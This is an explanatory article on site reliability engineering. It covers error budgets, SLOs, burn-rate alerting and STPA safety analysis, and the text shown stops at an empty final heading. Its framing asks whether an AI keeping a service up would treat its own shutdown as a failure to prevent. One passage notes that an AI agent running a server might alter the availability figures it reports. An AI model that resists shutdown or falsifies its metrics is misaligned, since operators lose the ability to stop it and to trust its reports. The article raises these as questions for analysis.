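# Error budgets in site reliability engineering, and whether a bounded uptime target would let an AI accept shutdown

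## Site reliability engineering and its vocabulary

Site reliability engineering (SRE) applies the methods of software engineering to running online services. It began at Google in 2003, and many other organisations have since adopted it. Its practitioners set a reliability target below 100 percent for each service. The failures that this target permits are the service's error budget, which developers can use up on new releases and experiments.

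An online service is a program, or more often many programs working together, that runs on a company's machines and that people reach over a network. The *Preface* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering gives web search, email and file storage as examples. A phone or browser sends the service a request, such as to open a message or save a file, and the service either answers or fails to. The company keeps changing the software while people are using it, so the work does not stop at launch. The *Preface* cites estimates that 40 to 90 percent of a system's total cost arises after launch.

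Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE, wrote Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book. He lists an SRE team's responsibilities as availability, latency (how long an answer takes), performance, efficiency, change management, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning. The daily work includes providing enough machines for next month's traffic, installing new versions, watching for errors, getting up at night when the service stops, and working out afterwards why it stopped.

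### Developers and operators

Companies historically had systems administrators assemble ready-made components into a service and deal with whatever went wrong. The developers, who wrote the product's own code, worked in a separate department. Treynor Sloss acknowledges that this arrangement had advantages, since many people knew how to do the job and many tools existed for it. But the administrators did much of the work by hand, so their number had to grow roughly in step with traffic.

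Treynor Sloss thinks the split in incentives cost companies more than the extra staff did. A company judged its developers on new features and how quickly they delivered them. It judged its operators, who carried the pagers, on whether the service stayed up. Most outages follow a change, such as a new version, configuration or type of traffic. He has joked on Google's podcast about SRE that he could make the company extremely reliable by shutting down the system that manages its source code and taking a couple of months' holiday. Google estimates from its own experience that changes to a live system cause roughly 70 percent of outages, so every launch that counted in a developer's favour put an operator's record at risk.

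Developers wanted to launch anything at any time, and operators wanted never to touch a working system again. Neither side could decently say so, so they fought through procedure. Operators set up launch reviews, with checklists that might include an item for every fault that had ever caused an outage. Developers learned to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", or they divided the product up so that fewer features came under review. According to *In Conversation*, Niall Murphy's interview with his colleague Treynor Sloss, developers in many companies threw their code over a wall to operators, who failed to make it work and threw it back.

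Developers also knew more about the time and testing that had gone into a release, while operators knew more about how the running service behaved. Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the 2016 book, adds that most pairs of teams had reached some informal balance between risk and effort, but could rarely prove that it was the best one rather than a result of who negotiated better.

### Google's production team and its books

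Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had worked only in software engineering, and he organised the group as he would have wanted it if he were a member. He describes site reliability engineering (SRE) as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". The "site" in the name was google.com.

In practice this meant hiring programmers to do operations. Between 50 and 60 percent of Google's SREs came through the standard process for hiring software engineers. The rest had nearly met that standard and had rarer skills, most often in networking or the internals of the Unix operating system. Treynor Sloss expected such people to get bored doing tasks by hand and write software to do them instead. Google also capped operational work (tickets, on-call shifts, manual chores) at 50 percent of an SRE team's time. When a team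 went over the cap, managers sent the excess work back to the developers, which gave them a reason to write code that needed less operational work.

The evidence that this works better than the alternatives comes mostly from the founder. He reports that engineers who arrive from a large competitor hostile to separate SRE teams change their minds within 18 months, and that they come to spend a half to a third as much development time for a similar result. But these engineers had already chosen to move to Google, and he concedes that separating developers from their service has very bad results when a company does it poorly. The competitor's approach is called DevOps. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* describes it as a looser philosophy that developed at several companies in response to the same split. It calls for breaking down barriers between departments, keeping changes small and frequent,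 and treating accidents as normal. SRE is narrower and more prescriptive, and the error budget is one of its prescriptions. Even at Google, most services have no SRE team, and their developers run them.

Google's engineers published *Site Reliability Engineering* in 2016, with some 70 contributors. Treynor Sloss had thought it might reach 3,000 copies, which by his own account was an underestimate of two orders of magnitude. According to Google's *Preface* to the follow-up volume, readers did not know how to apply the principles in their own companies and suspected that the approach was feasible only at Google's scale and in its culture. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) responded with more detail on implementation and contributions from engineers at companies such as Evernote and The New York Times.

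A second edition of the first book followed in October 2026, announced in Beyer and Huska's *SRE book second edition* (2026). Google rewrote it completely to cover cloud computing and AI, though InfoQ's *Ten Years On, Google Updates the SRE Book for the AI Era* (2026) finds that it keeps the original emphasis on applying software engineering to operations. Error budgets have changed mainly in how teams track and enforce them. In 2016 teams tracked them by hand against basic availability figures. Google now describes several layers of objectives, alerts based on how fast a budget is being used up, and software that applies the agreed policy automatically, according to ＠IT's *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？* (2026), a Japanese trade report on the new edition.

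### Availability, indicators, objectives and agreements

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), an appendix to the workbook, describes a small fictional service, a multiplayer mobile game, that will illustrate all the definitions. The game's developers release new server code every day, and its servers receive 1,000,000 requests in four weeks.

Availability is the share of time a service works, or the share of valid requests it answers successfully. The time-based measure divides the minutes the game was up by all the minutes in the period. Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes, so a game that was down for 40 of them had an availability of about 99.9 percent. Google mostly prefers the request-based measure, because a service that runs in data centres around the world is nearly always up somewhere. If 600 of a million requests fail, availability is 99.94 percent. The two measures can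 give very different results, because 40 minutes of downtime loses very few requests when hardly anyone is playing but may lose thousands on a busy evening.

Engineers describe high availability by counting the nines in the percentage. Each further nine cuts the permitted failure to a tenth. For the game, the arithmetic over four weeks comes out like this:

| Target | In nines | Failed requests permitted, out of 1,000,000 | Equivalent downtime |
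|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | 10,000 | 6 hours 43 minutes |
| 99.9% | three | 1,000 | 40 minutes |
| 99.95% | three and a half | 500 | 20 minutes |
| 99.99% | four | 100 | 4 minutes |
| 99.999% | five | 10 | 24 seconds |

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity that shows how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the workbook, recommends writing it as a fraction:

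SLI = good events / total events

The result runs from 0 percent, when nothing works, to 100 percent, when nothing is broken. For the game's availability, the good events are successful responses and the total is all requests. The team still has to decide what counts as good. In the workbook's example, a response counts as a failure only if the server returns an error code for a server-side fault. A response with a wrong score can therefore count as a success, so a team that cares about correct scores needs a second indicator for correctness.

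A service level objective (SLO) is the target that a team sets for an indicator over a stated period. The game's objective is that 99.9 percent of requests succeed over four weeks. An objective can also cap a quantity, such as keeping the average search time below 100 milliseconds, or keep it within a range. Treynor Sloss says that choosing the number is a product question, not a technical one, because it depends on what users will be happy with and what alternatives they have. The number stays below 100 percent because users cannot notice the last small gain in reliability, and pursuing it delays improvements.

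People often confuse the objective with the service level agreement (SLA), which is a contract with customers that attaches consequences to missing a level of service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an objective. Suppose the game's makers promised a tournament organiser a refund whenever availability fell below 99.5 percent. That promise would be an agreement, and the stricter 99.9 percent would remain the team's own objective, giving the team some room to notice trouble before it owes a refund. Google has done the same for its paid office software, with a contractual target of 99.9 percent and a stricter internal one. Its public search engine has no agreement, although an outage still reduces the company's advertising revenue and harms its reputation.

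### The error budget

The error budget is one minus the objective, or the amount of failure a service may have in the period:

error budget = 1 − SLO = 1 − 0.999 = 0.1 percent

permitted failures = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

If a faulty release makes 200 requests fail, it has used 20 percent of the budget, and 800 failures remain for the rest of the four weeks. (Google's chapter on objectives also has a looser usage, in which the error budget is the rate at which a service may miss its objectives. The definition as one minus the objective is the one that the policies and the arithmetic of SRE rely on.)

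The error budget changed the argument between developers and operators. In Google's procedure, product managers set the objective, the monitoring system provides a neutral measurement of the result, and new releases may go out until the budget is used up. After that, only urgent fixes are released. The SREs no longer aim for zero outages or have to guess whether a particular feature has been tested enough. An outage that fits within the budget is an expected part of changing the product. Developers also gain a reason to be careful. If the game has a steady error rate of 0.1 percent even without releases, those errors use up the whole budget and gain the developers nothing, so they have an interest in fixing the underlying fault.

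Several development teams usually share a service, and they began to police one another because one team's poorly tested feature could use up the error budget and block another's launch a week later. Treynor Sloss had not foreseen this effect. Error budgets depend on SREs having real authority to stop a launch. At Google, disputes went as high as the chief executive a few times, and Murphy and Treynor record that senior management always backed the SRE team. They acknowledge that other companies may not offer that support.

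### Satiable targets

Taken at face value, an objective of 99.9 percent is a satiable target, meaning that beyond a certain level, more of the measured quantity adds no value. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of AI, explains the term using the need for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will struggle hard to reach the surface, but a person with enough air doesn't think about it or hoard canisters. The desire for wealth is less satiable, since most people with an easy chance of much more would probably take it.

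The contrast is with a team that wants as much uptime as possible. Google notes that some services with monitoring but no formal objective have an "unspoken goal of 100% uptime", which comes to much the same thing. Let *A* be the game's availability over four weeks and *T* the target of 99.9 percent. The two goals then value the result differently:

as much uptime as possible: value = *A*

satiable target: value = min(*A*, *T*)

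The team that wants as much uptime as possible and the team with the satiable target both prefer 2,000 failures to 3,000, since both totals exceed the 1,000 that the target allows. Once the target is met, the first team still prefers 400 failures to 900, and 399 to 400, all the way down to none, while the second considers 400 and 900 equally good. An interruption that makes 300 requests fail is therefore always a loss to the first team, but it is a loss to the second only if it leaves the total above 1,000.

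The flat part of that second formula is an idealisation. Google justifies it on the grounds that almost all users should be happy above a well-chosen objective, but some would not be, and the players who met failures 401 to 900 would presumably have preferred the better month. Google also goes a little further than the formula and regards a large surplus of reliability as a waste of effort that could have gone into features.

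The economist Herbert Simon distinguished maximisers, which always prefer more of the quantity they pursue, from satisficers, which accept any option that meets a set level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether reaching a target changes how they choose. It makes no difference to a maximiser, whereas a satisficer explores while no option meets the level and settles down once one does. An SRE team with an error budget behaves much like a satisficer, working on reliability when the service is below its objective and on other things when it is above.

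Suppose an AI system, instead of those engineers, kept the game running to meet an uptime target that could be fully satisfied. Would it let authorized people switch it off, or would it still treat its own shutdown as a failure to prevent?

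## Why 100 percent is the wrong target

A target that a team can fully satisfy makes sense only if extra reliability eventually stops being worth its cost. In the opening chapter of its 2016 book, Google calls 100 percent the wrong reliability target for "basically everything". The argument is that users don't care about the last small gains, that pursuing them delays new features, and that costs rise steeply with each additional nine.

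### What another nine costs and earns

Google estimates in its chapter on risk that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. The money pays for spare machines that take over when others fail or need maintenance, and for engineers' time. In *10x/9 Rule*, Ewerlof uses a rule of thumb that each additional nine multiplies the cost by ten, but acknowledges that the cost has no exact formula.

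Neither figure comes with data, but there is good reason to expect a steep rise. Nobody can wake up, open a laptop and find a fault in the 24 seconds of downtime that five nines allow the multiplayer game, so the software has to detect failures and recover on its own. A company that has relied on people with pagers would have to rebuild much of its system.

For the benefit, Google gives the example of a service with revenue of $1 million, in which every request is worth the same. Its owners are considering a move from 99.9 to 99.99 percent:

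gain in availability = 99.99% − 99.9% = 0.09%

value of the gain = $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

The improvement is worth making if it costs less than $900. The limit is $9,000 for the step before it and $90 for the step after, because each added nine removes a tenth as many failures as the previous one. Suppose the first step costs $500 (an invented figure). The table compares three assumptions about the cost of the later steps.

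| Step | Value of the gain | Cost if it never rises | Cost if it rises tenfold | Cost if it rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | $9,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | $900 | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | $90 | $500 | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |

The owners should stop at 99.9 percent if costs rise at either rate, and at 99.99 percent even if costs never rise. So the size of the business matters more than the disagreement over the multiplier. With revenue of $1 billion, the move from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would be worth $900,000. The argument shows that there is a stopping point, but the owners of each service have to work out where it is.

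The $900 figure is also imprecise, because it assumes that the revenue from a failed request is lost for good. Murphy points out in *Do We Know Why We Really Want Reliability?* that people are used to refreshing a page and almost always come back, even after longer outages, which would make the true loss smaller. Damage to a company's reputation would make it larger, though Google admits that this is very hard to measure.

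### What users can notice

Google's best-known illustration is a person with a smartphone that works 99 percent of the time. A request succeeds only if both the phone and the service work, so if they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

with a 99.99% service: 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 98.990%

with a 99.999% service: 0.99 × 0.99999 ≈ 98.999%

Raising a service's reliability from 99.99 to 99.999 percent prevents about 9 failures in 100,000 requests, while a phone that is 99 percent reliable causes 1,000. Internet connections also add failures. Google measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01 and 1 percent, and suggests that teams use this range as a benchmark when they can't translate reliability into revenue. Once a service fails less often than the connection does, users can't tell its failures from the connection's.

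This works well for thinly scattered failures. But a service with 99.99 percent availability can be down for 53 minutes a year, and if those minutes all fall on one afternoon, users will notice. Other websites will still load, so they will know their phones are not to blame. The target alone does not distinguish a constant trickle of errors from an occasional full outage, and Google acknowledges that the two can produce the same total but affect the business very differently.

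The premise is even weaker when the "user" is another program, with no phone or home connection in between. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that most Google services aim for 99.99 percent, but some have an internal target of 99.999 percent, notably global cloud services, which other companies run their software on.

### The target as a minimum and a maximum

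While engineers are making a service more reliable, they aren't adding features its users can see. Most outages follow a change, so one of the easiest ways to make a service more stable is to change it less. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower uptime target than its business products because YouTube was still growing quickly and needed new features more. Airlines put uptime first. In Google Prodcast's *The One with Startups and Adam Fletcher*, Fletcher, who used to build airline reservation systems, jokes that the industry has "100% uptime, no nines". The host adds that this takes enormous amounts of money and time and is possible only for a very limited set of functions.

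This is why Google describes the availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum". A team with a target of 99.99 percent should exceed it, but not by much. Suppose the game ends its four weeks with 50 failed requests out of a permitted 1,000. The players have had a good month, but the developers could have released more often, tidied up old code or run the game on fewer machines, with 950 permitted failures left to cover the risk. One such month may be luck, but a large unused budget month after month suggests that the team is giving up too much for stability.

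The maximum is therefore mostly a limit on effort. Google does think that users are worse off with an extremely reliable service, because they get fewer features. The extra uptime itself does no harm unless people come to depend on it, and Google has caused outages on purpose to prevent that. The formula min(*A*, *T*) leaves out the resources that reliability takes. With those included, a team should prefer uptime slightly above its target.

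### Dependencies

A service can also fail because something it relies on has failed. Treynor and colleagues call a component a critical dependency if its malfunction makes the service malfunction too. Suppose the game needs a login service, a database and a network, each available 99.9 percent of the time, and that they fail independently:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

About 3,000 requests in a million would then fail even if the game's developers made no mistakes, and their budget is 1,000. Under Google's "rule of the extra 9", a rule of thumb, a critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. If the three components each reach 99.99 percent, they cause about 300 failures and leave 700 in the developers' budget.

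Treynor and colleagues work through a larger case, a service with a target of 99.99 percent and five critical dependencies at 99.999 percent. At failure rates this low, adding the failures gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the availabilities. A year has 525,600 minutes:

permitted downtime = 0.01% × 525,600 ≈ 53 minutes

downtime from dependencies = 5 × 0.001% × 525,600 ≈ 26 minutes

left for the service's own faults = 53 − 26 = 27 minutes

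The service runs in five separate parts, each with a fifth of the load. Its engineers expect one full outage a year and three that each affect only one part, which together equal 1.6 full outages (1 + 3 × 0.2). Dividing 27 minutes by 1.6 gives them about 17 minutes to deal with each outage. The monitoring system takes 2 minutes to raise the alarm and the engineer on call takes 5 to start work, so 10 minutes remain for the repair.

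The rule does not require another nine at every layer of dependencies beneath the service. A component that several others rely on counts only once, no matter how deep it is. Services typically have five to ten critical dependencies. If these share half of the error budget equally, each gets between a twentieth and a tenth of the whole, so each needs roughly one more nine than the service.

Duplication can make a system more available than its individual components. If three copies of some data are each available 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all three are unavailable at once is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. In practice they don't fail independently, because one broken network link can cut off several copies together. The real availability is therefore well above 99.9 percent but far below the 99.9999999 percent that independent failures would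 give.

All of this makes 100 percent unattainable, but a team could still try to get as close as possible. Its only reasons to stop are the costs and users' indifference.

### Pacemakers, brakes and damaged files

Google's engineers have always exempted pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from the rule that 100 percent is the wrong target. They do not spell out why, but the usual reasons for stopping short of 100 percent clearly don't apply to these devices. Pacemaker failures aren't masked by something less reliable between the device and the patient, and few patients would accept missed heartbeats in return for new features. The exemption makes more sense as a warning about this than as a claim that nobody tolerates any risk, since designers of safety-critical systems typically build a risk tolerance into the product's definition, according to Google's own chapter on risk.

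The arguments against a 100 percent target do not always apply, even to online services. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, compares a 99.99 percent target for uptime with the same target for intact data. The uptime target permits about an hour of downtime a year, which is probably better than most users expect. The data target permits up to 200 kilobytes of garbled data in a 2-gigabyte file, enough to ruin most programs and databases.

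Google's remedies give up some uptime to keep data correct. If engineers spot a damaged file before anyone opens it, take it offline and repair it within half an hour, the file is still available for 99.99 percent of the year, and its owner never sees the damage. But users may leave during a long outage even if their data survives. One email provider lost access to its users' messages for a week and announced that they were gone for good. By the time it recovered them, its furious users had set up accounts elsewhere.

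### Losses with a budget of zero

Falzone and SRE's founder, Treynor Sloss, describe a much larger group of exceptions in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024). They write that error budgets worked well for web services that mostly stored no data of their own, but that Google's products now face losses that must never happen, including privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations. They describe these as "error budgets of zero".

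An ordinary error budget works because a team can watch failures accumulate and slow down before there are too many. With a budget of zero, the first failure exceeds it, and halting releases afterwards does not undo a failure such as a leaked private message. Google's incident reviews have a similar weakness, since engineers need an incident to learn from. In Google Prodcast's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Snover recalls that Treynor Sloss recruited him to find a way to balance reliability and innovation "without the loss".

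They turned to control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer systems. Nancy Leveson of MIT had built on it in the early 2000s to develop STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of component failures. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback about its state and decides what to do next. If the feedback is wrong, the controller can do harm even when it works as designed.

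*The Intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a set of slides on Google's practice, distinguishes reliability, which means meeting requirements over time, from safety, which means the absence of losses. Klein gives the example of a butter knife and an electrical socket. Both are very reliable, but a person who puts the knife into the socket gets electrocuted.

Engineers apply the theory using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). They list the losses they cannot accept, and then the hazard states, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. Then they identify what could create a hazard state: a necessary action that is not taken, a wrong action, an action at the wrong time, or one that lasts too long or stops too soon. A system may stay in a hazard state for weeks before any harm occurs, which gives engineers a chance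 to intervene.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with an incident from 2021. Google sets quotas on the computing resources that its internal services may use, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received far too low a figure for one critical service and calculated a new quota well below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no notice that a reduction was pending. When the delay ran out, the new quota took effect and caused a significant outage.

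The rightsizer had behaved as designed. The quota had not yet changed during those weeks, so the pending cut would not have used any of the service's error budget. An engineer using STPA would have asked how the rightsizer could cut a quota below what a service needed, and would soon have looked at the complicated calculation that supplied its usage figures. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rightsizer's decisions and much less to its feedback.

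Google had given a very similar explanation for an outage in December 2020. Bergen and Grant (2020) reported in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* that it began with changes to the tools that identify logged-in users. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that parts of an old quota system recorded the identification service's usage as zero, a grace period delayed the effect, and the existing safety checks did not cover that value. This may be the same incident, although Falzone and Treynor Sloss give a later year and do not name the service.

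The example supports STPA more than it supports budgets of zero, because the harm was an outage, which an ordinary error budget covers, and no data leaked. It does show that a service can be comfortably within its budget while weeks away from a serious failure.

The evidence on how well STPA works comes from the people who promote it at Google. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say their analyses have uncovered hundreds of dangerous scenarios, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. Klein describes a planned system for showing closed roads on Google Maps, in which five engineers found seven design flaws in a total of 27 hours. In one, the software compared each new list of closures with the previous list and added only the differences. If an update failed, the next comparison would show nothing new, and the closure would never reach the map.

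Google's engineers had applied such methods to dozens of critical systems by March 2026, according to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026). None of these accounts compares the number of outages with and without STPA. Quotas caused trouble again in June 2025, when Google had to bypass a faulty quota check to end a major cloud outage (TrustLayer, *Google Cloud Major Outage*).

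### What remains of the claim

In practice Google is less strict about zero than the phrase suggests. Snover calls the MIT practitioners "absolutists" because the designers of a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier have to deal with every hazard they find, an approach he says doesn't work for commercial software. Google's teams weigh the cost of each fix, look for cases where 20 percent of the expense removes 80 percent of the problems, and usually complete only about a fifth of a full analysis. The permitted number of privacy breaches is still zero, but cost helps limit the effort that goes into preventing them, much as it does for uptime.

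The choice of which losses to list also matters a lot. The worked example in STAMP Workshop (2026) includes among its hazards both an unreachable service and a service that sends data to people who should not have it. If engineers treated both as things that must never happen, the target would again be 100 percent uptime. Google Prodcast's guests avoid this only by ranking losses. Klein calls every loss unacceptable, but considers some more unacceptable than others.

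Google still uses error budgets for availability. Google's *AI in SRE* describes a risk check that considers the state of the error budget, current incidents and the time of day when an AI agent proposes an action on live systems. But Google no longer presents the budget as a complete account of risk. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a third chapter about safety engineering, where the 2016 edition had *Embracing Risk*.

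The original claim holds best for the availability of ordinary online services, and Google has to sacrifice availability when it conflicts with preventing a loss the company will not accept. In 2016, Google was already using the example of an application that stores people's contacts. Engineers can keep the application running while they fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load. But if it starts showing one person's private contacts to another, they should take the whole service down until they have fixed the problem, even if it is answering every request.

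## How the budget is measured and used up

How much of its error budget a service has used depends on what its engineers choose to count. If they count only whether requests get an answer, a leak of private contacts can leave the service's availability unchanged.

### Calculating what is left

For the multiplayer game, the team first chooses the valid events. Suppose the servers receive 1,020,000 requests in four weeks, 20,000 of them from the team's own test programs. No player is waiting for those answers, so the team leaves them out and has 1,000,000 valid requests. O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* advises making only a few such exclusions. The team then counts the bad events, say 600 responses with a server error code, and divides:

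error rate = bad events / valid events = 600 / 1,000,000 = 0.06%

The team subtracts this from its allowance of 0.1 percent to find the share of the budget that is left:

budget left = (0.1% − 0.06%) / 0.1% = 40%

The result also depends on where the team counts requests. A server's log leaves out requests that never reached the server. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, records some of these, and Google uses it in its worked example. Software on the player's phone comes closest to measuring what the player experiences, but its figures may arrive late and include failures of the mobile network. O'Reilly also sees a conflict of interest when a server supplies the figures on its own responses. The server may be unable to detect that a response is wrong, and an AI agent running it might also be able to alter the figures.

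### Minutes or requests

The two measures of availability have similar formulas:

time-based availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

request-based availability = successful requests / valid requests

To see how much they can differ, suppose the game receives 5 requests a minute at four in the morning and 75 at eight in the evening, and it goes down completely for 40 minutes. Players keep sending requests at the usual rate during the outage.

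| Time of outage | Failed requests | Time-based availability | Budget used, by time | Request-based availability | Budget used, by requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 200 | 99.90% | 99% | 99.98% | 20% |
| 8 p.m. | 3,000 | 99.90% | 99% | 99.70% | 300% |

*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) criticizes time-based measures for giving a night outage the same weight as one at the busiest hour. The request-based figure is the better guide to total harm, though an outage at four in the morning still affects the few people trying to play then.

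A time-based measure also needs a rule for deciding when a partly broken service is down. The contract for Google's office software drew the line at an error rate of 5 percent, so a rate of 5.1 percent counted the same as 99 percent, while 5 percent counted as no downtime. A request-based measure is distorted when people and programs change their behavior during an outage. Some people give up and stop sending requests, which makes the outage look smaller, and some programs retry repeatedly, which makes it look larger.

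Downtime is still the easier allowance to picture:

allowed downtime = (1 − SLO) × length of the period

A 99.9 percent target over 30 days allows 0.001 × 43,200 minutes of downtime, or 43.2 minutes. Google's *Availability Table* lists the downtime allowed at the same target over longer periods.

| Objective | 30 days | Quarter | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 21.6 hours | 3.65 days |
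| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 2.16 hours | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes | 12.96 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 25.9 seconds | 1.3 minutes | 5.26 minutes |

The figures assume no planned downtime, which some teams don't count against the budget. They also assume each outage blocks every request. If a fault blocks only a tenth of requests and traffic is steady, the allowance lasts ten times as long.

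### Rolling and calendar periods

A team can measure its objective over a calendar period, such as a month, and start each period with a full budget. Or it can use a rolling window, which covers the most recent four weeks and drops the oldest day as each new day is added.

Suppose 900 of the game's requests fail on 30 June and another 900 on 1 July. With a budget of 1,000 failures for each calendar month, the game can meet its objective in both months. A rolling window ending on 1 July includes all 1,800 failures, which is far over budget. Google considers rolling windows closer to the users' experience, because users still remember an outage on the last day of the month when the next month begins. It recommends four weeks instead of 30 days so that every window contains the same number of weekends.

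The choice also affects how teams behave. Near the end of a calendar month, a team with 800 permitted failures left has a reason to push out its riskiest releases, since the unused allowance is about to expire. A team that has exceeded its budget only has to wait a few days for a new one. Codemia's *SLOs and Error Budgets in Practice* describes a team whose faulty releases in the first week regularly used up the month's budget. The team stopped releasing, then shipped the whole backlog at once on the first of the next month, so outages clustered at the start of every month. The incentive is easy to see, though this is one anecdote about an unnamed team.

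A rolling window has no end date, so waiting for a reset doesn't help. But a large outage stays in the count for the full four weeks, even if the team fixed the cause within the hour, and then drops out from one day to the next.

Calendar periods fit better with billing and planning. Ewerlof's *SLO Compliance Period* recommends them for contracts with customers, where the provider wants a measure that favors it. But partway through a period, nobody knows how many requests are still to come. According to Google Cloud's *Concepts in service monitoring*, its software projects the total from the traffic so far. If the game has received 400,000 requests halfway through its four weeks, the projected budget is 800 failures. If traffic then picks up and the projection reaches a million requests, the budget grows to 1,000 failures, and the amount left can rise even though no old failure has dropped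 out of the count.

Mixing calendar and rolling periods causes confusion. In September 2025, an engineer at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, noticed that the budget display for a service called Citoid began the new quarter at around 40 percent instead of 100. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pyrra calculations for the Initial error budget value of calendar windows* traces this to the monitoring tool, which always looked back four weeks and so included failures from the previous quarter. Citoid's objective of 99.5 percent allowed an error rate of 0.5 percent, and its recent rate was about 0.3 percent, so the tool calculated the remaining budget as (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 40 percent.

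### Burn rate and alerts

Having 40 percent of the budget left is worrying on the second day of the period and comfortable on the second-to-last. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* therefore uses the burn rate, which compares the speed at which a service is using its budget with the speed that would make it last exactly to the end:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − SLO)

share of the budget used = burn rate × duration / length of the period

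With an objective of 99.9 percent over 30 days, an error rate of 0.1 percent gives a burn rate of 1, and the budget lasts all 30 days. An error rate of 1 percent gives a burn rate of 10 and uses up the budget in three days. A total outage gives a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

Engineers want an alert when something is using a significant part of the budget, and preferably not otherwise. Alerting whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1 percent can produce 144 alerts a day for a service that still meets its objective. But a single high threshold can miss serious problems. If the alert goes off only above a burn rate of 36 over one hour, which corresponds to 5 percent of the budget, a service can run at a burn rate of 35 and exhaust its budget in 20.5 hours without any alert.

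Google suggests starting with three thresholds. It chooses how much of the budget an event may use before someone should know about it, and the formula gives the burn rate. Thirty days contain 720 hours:

| Budget used | Within | Burn rate | Error rate at 99.9% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4 | 1.44% | Page the engineer on call |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6 | 0.6% | Page the engineer on call |
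| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 / 72 = 1 | 0.1% | File a ticket for working hours |

In a total outage with steady traffic, the average error rate over the past hour passes 1.44 percent after 52 seconds, but it stays high for most of an hour after engineers fix the fault. Google's remedy is to also check a window one-twelfth as long and to alert only while both averages are above the threshold. The one-hour alert then stops about five minutes after the errors do. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, adopts the one-hour threshold and the short windows.

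These thresholds don't suit every objective. At 99.999 percent, a total outage uses up a month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have taken their next measurement. Engineers can protect such a target only by making total outages very unlikely. For example, they can release a new version to 1 percent of users first, so that if it fails completely, it takes 43 minutes to use up the budget. At 90 percent, a total outage has a burn rate of only 10, which is too low to trigger the one-hour alert.

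### One month's budget

Suppose the game's million requests arrive evenly, at about 1,500 an hour, and the team begins its four weeks with the full budget of 1,000 failures.

On day 3 a faulty release makes a fifth of requests fail. The one-hour alert goes off after about four minutes, and the team restores the old version within the hour. From day 8 to day 21 a small bug makes 0.06 percent of requests fail. On day 24 the outside company that handles the game's logins has a total outage, and nobody can play for 20 minutes.

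| Event | Error rate | Burn rate | Failures | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release, 1 hour | 20% | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| Slow leak of errors, 14 days | 0.06% | 0.6 | 300 | 400 |
| Login supplier's outage, 20 minutes | 100% | 1,000 | 500 | −100 |

The month ends with 1,100 failures and an availability of 99.89 percent, just short of the objective. The slow leak used as much of the budget as the release did, but it never set off an alert because its burn rate stayed below 1. On its own, the leak would not have made the team miss the objective, but it used up budget that the team needed on day 24.

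*Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) recommends sorting failures by cause in this way, because each cause needs a different remedy. A team can make its releases smaller or less frequent, and search its logs for a bug that steadily uses up the budget. When a supplier causes the failures, the team can only negotiate with the supplier or change its own service to cope better with them.

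Which problem to fix first depends on how often it happens as well as how much of the budget it uses each time. In Google's example, a bad release used 13 percent of a four-week budget and a database failure used 65 percent. But the company had two or three bad releases a year and only one database failure in five years, so on average the releases used at least twice as much of the budget.

A time-based measure would have given very different results for the game's month. If the team had counted every minute with an error rate above 5 percent as downtime, the release would have used 60 minutes, more than the whole allowance of 40. The supplier's outage would have used 20 minutes, and the leak would have used none.

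The choice of period also affects when the team has budget again. If the budget reset every four weeks, the team would have 1,000 permitted failures again on day 29. With a rolling window, the budget stays overspent until day 31, when the failed release drops out of the count. If nothing else has gone wrong, that leaves 200.

### Where the measure misleads

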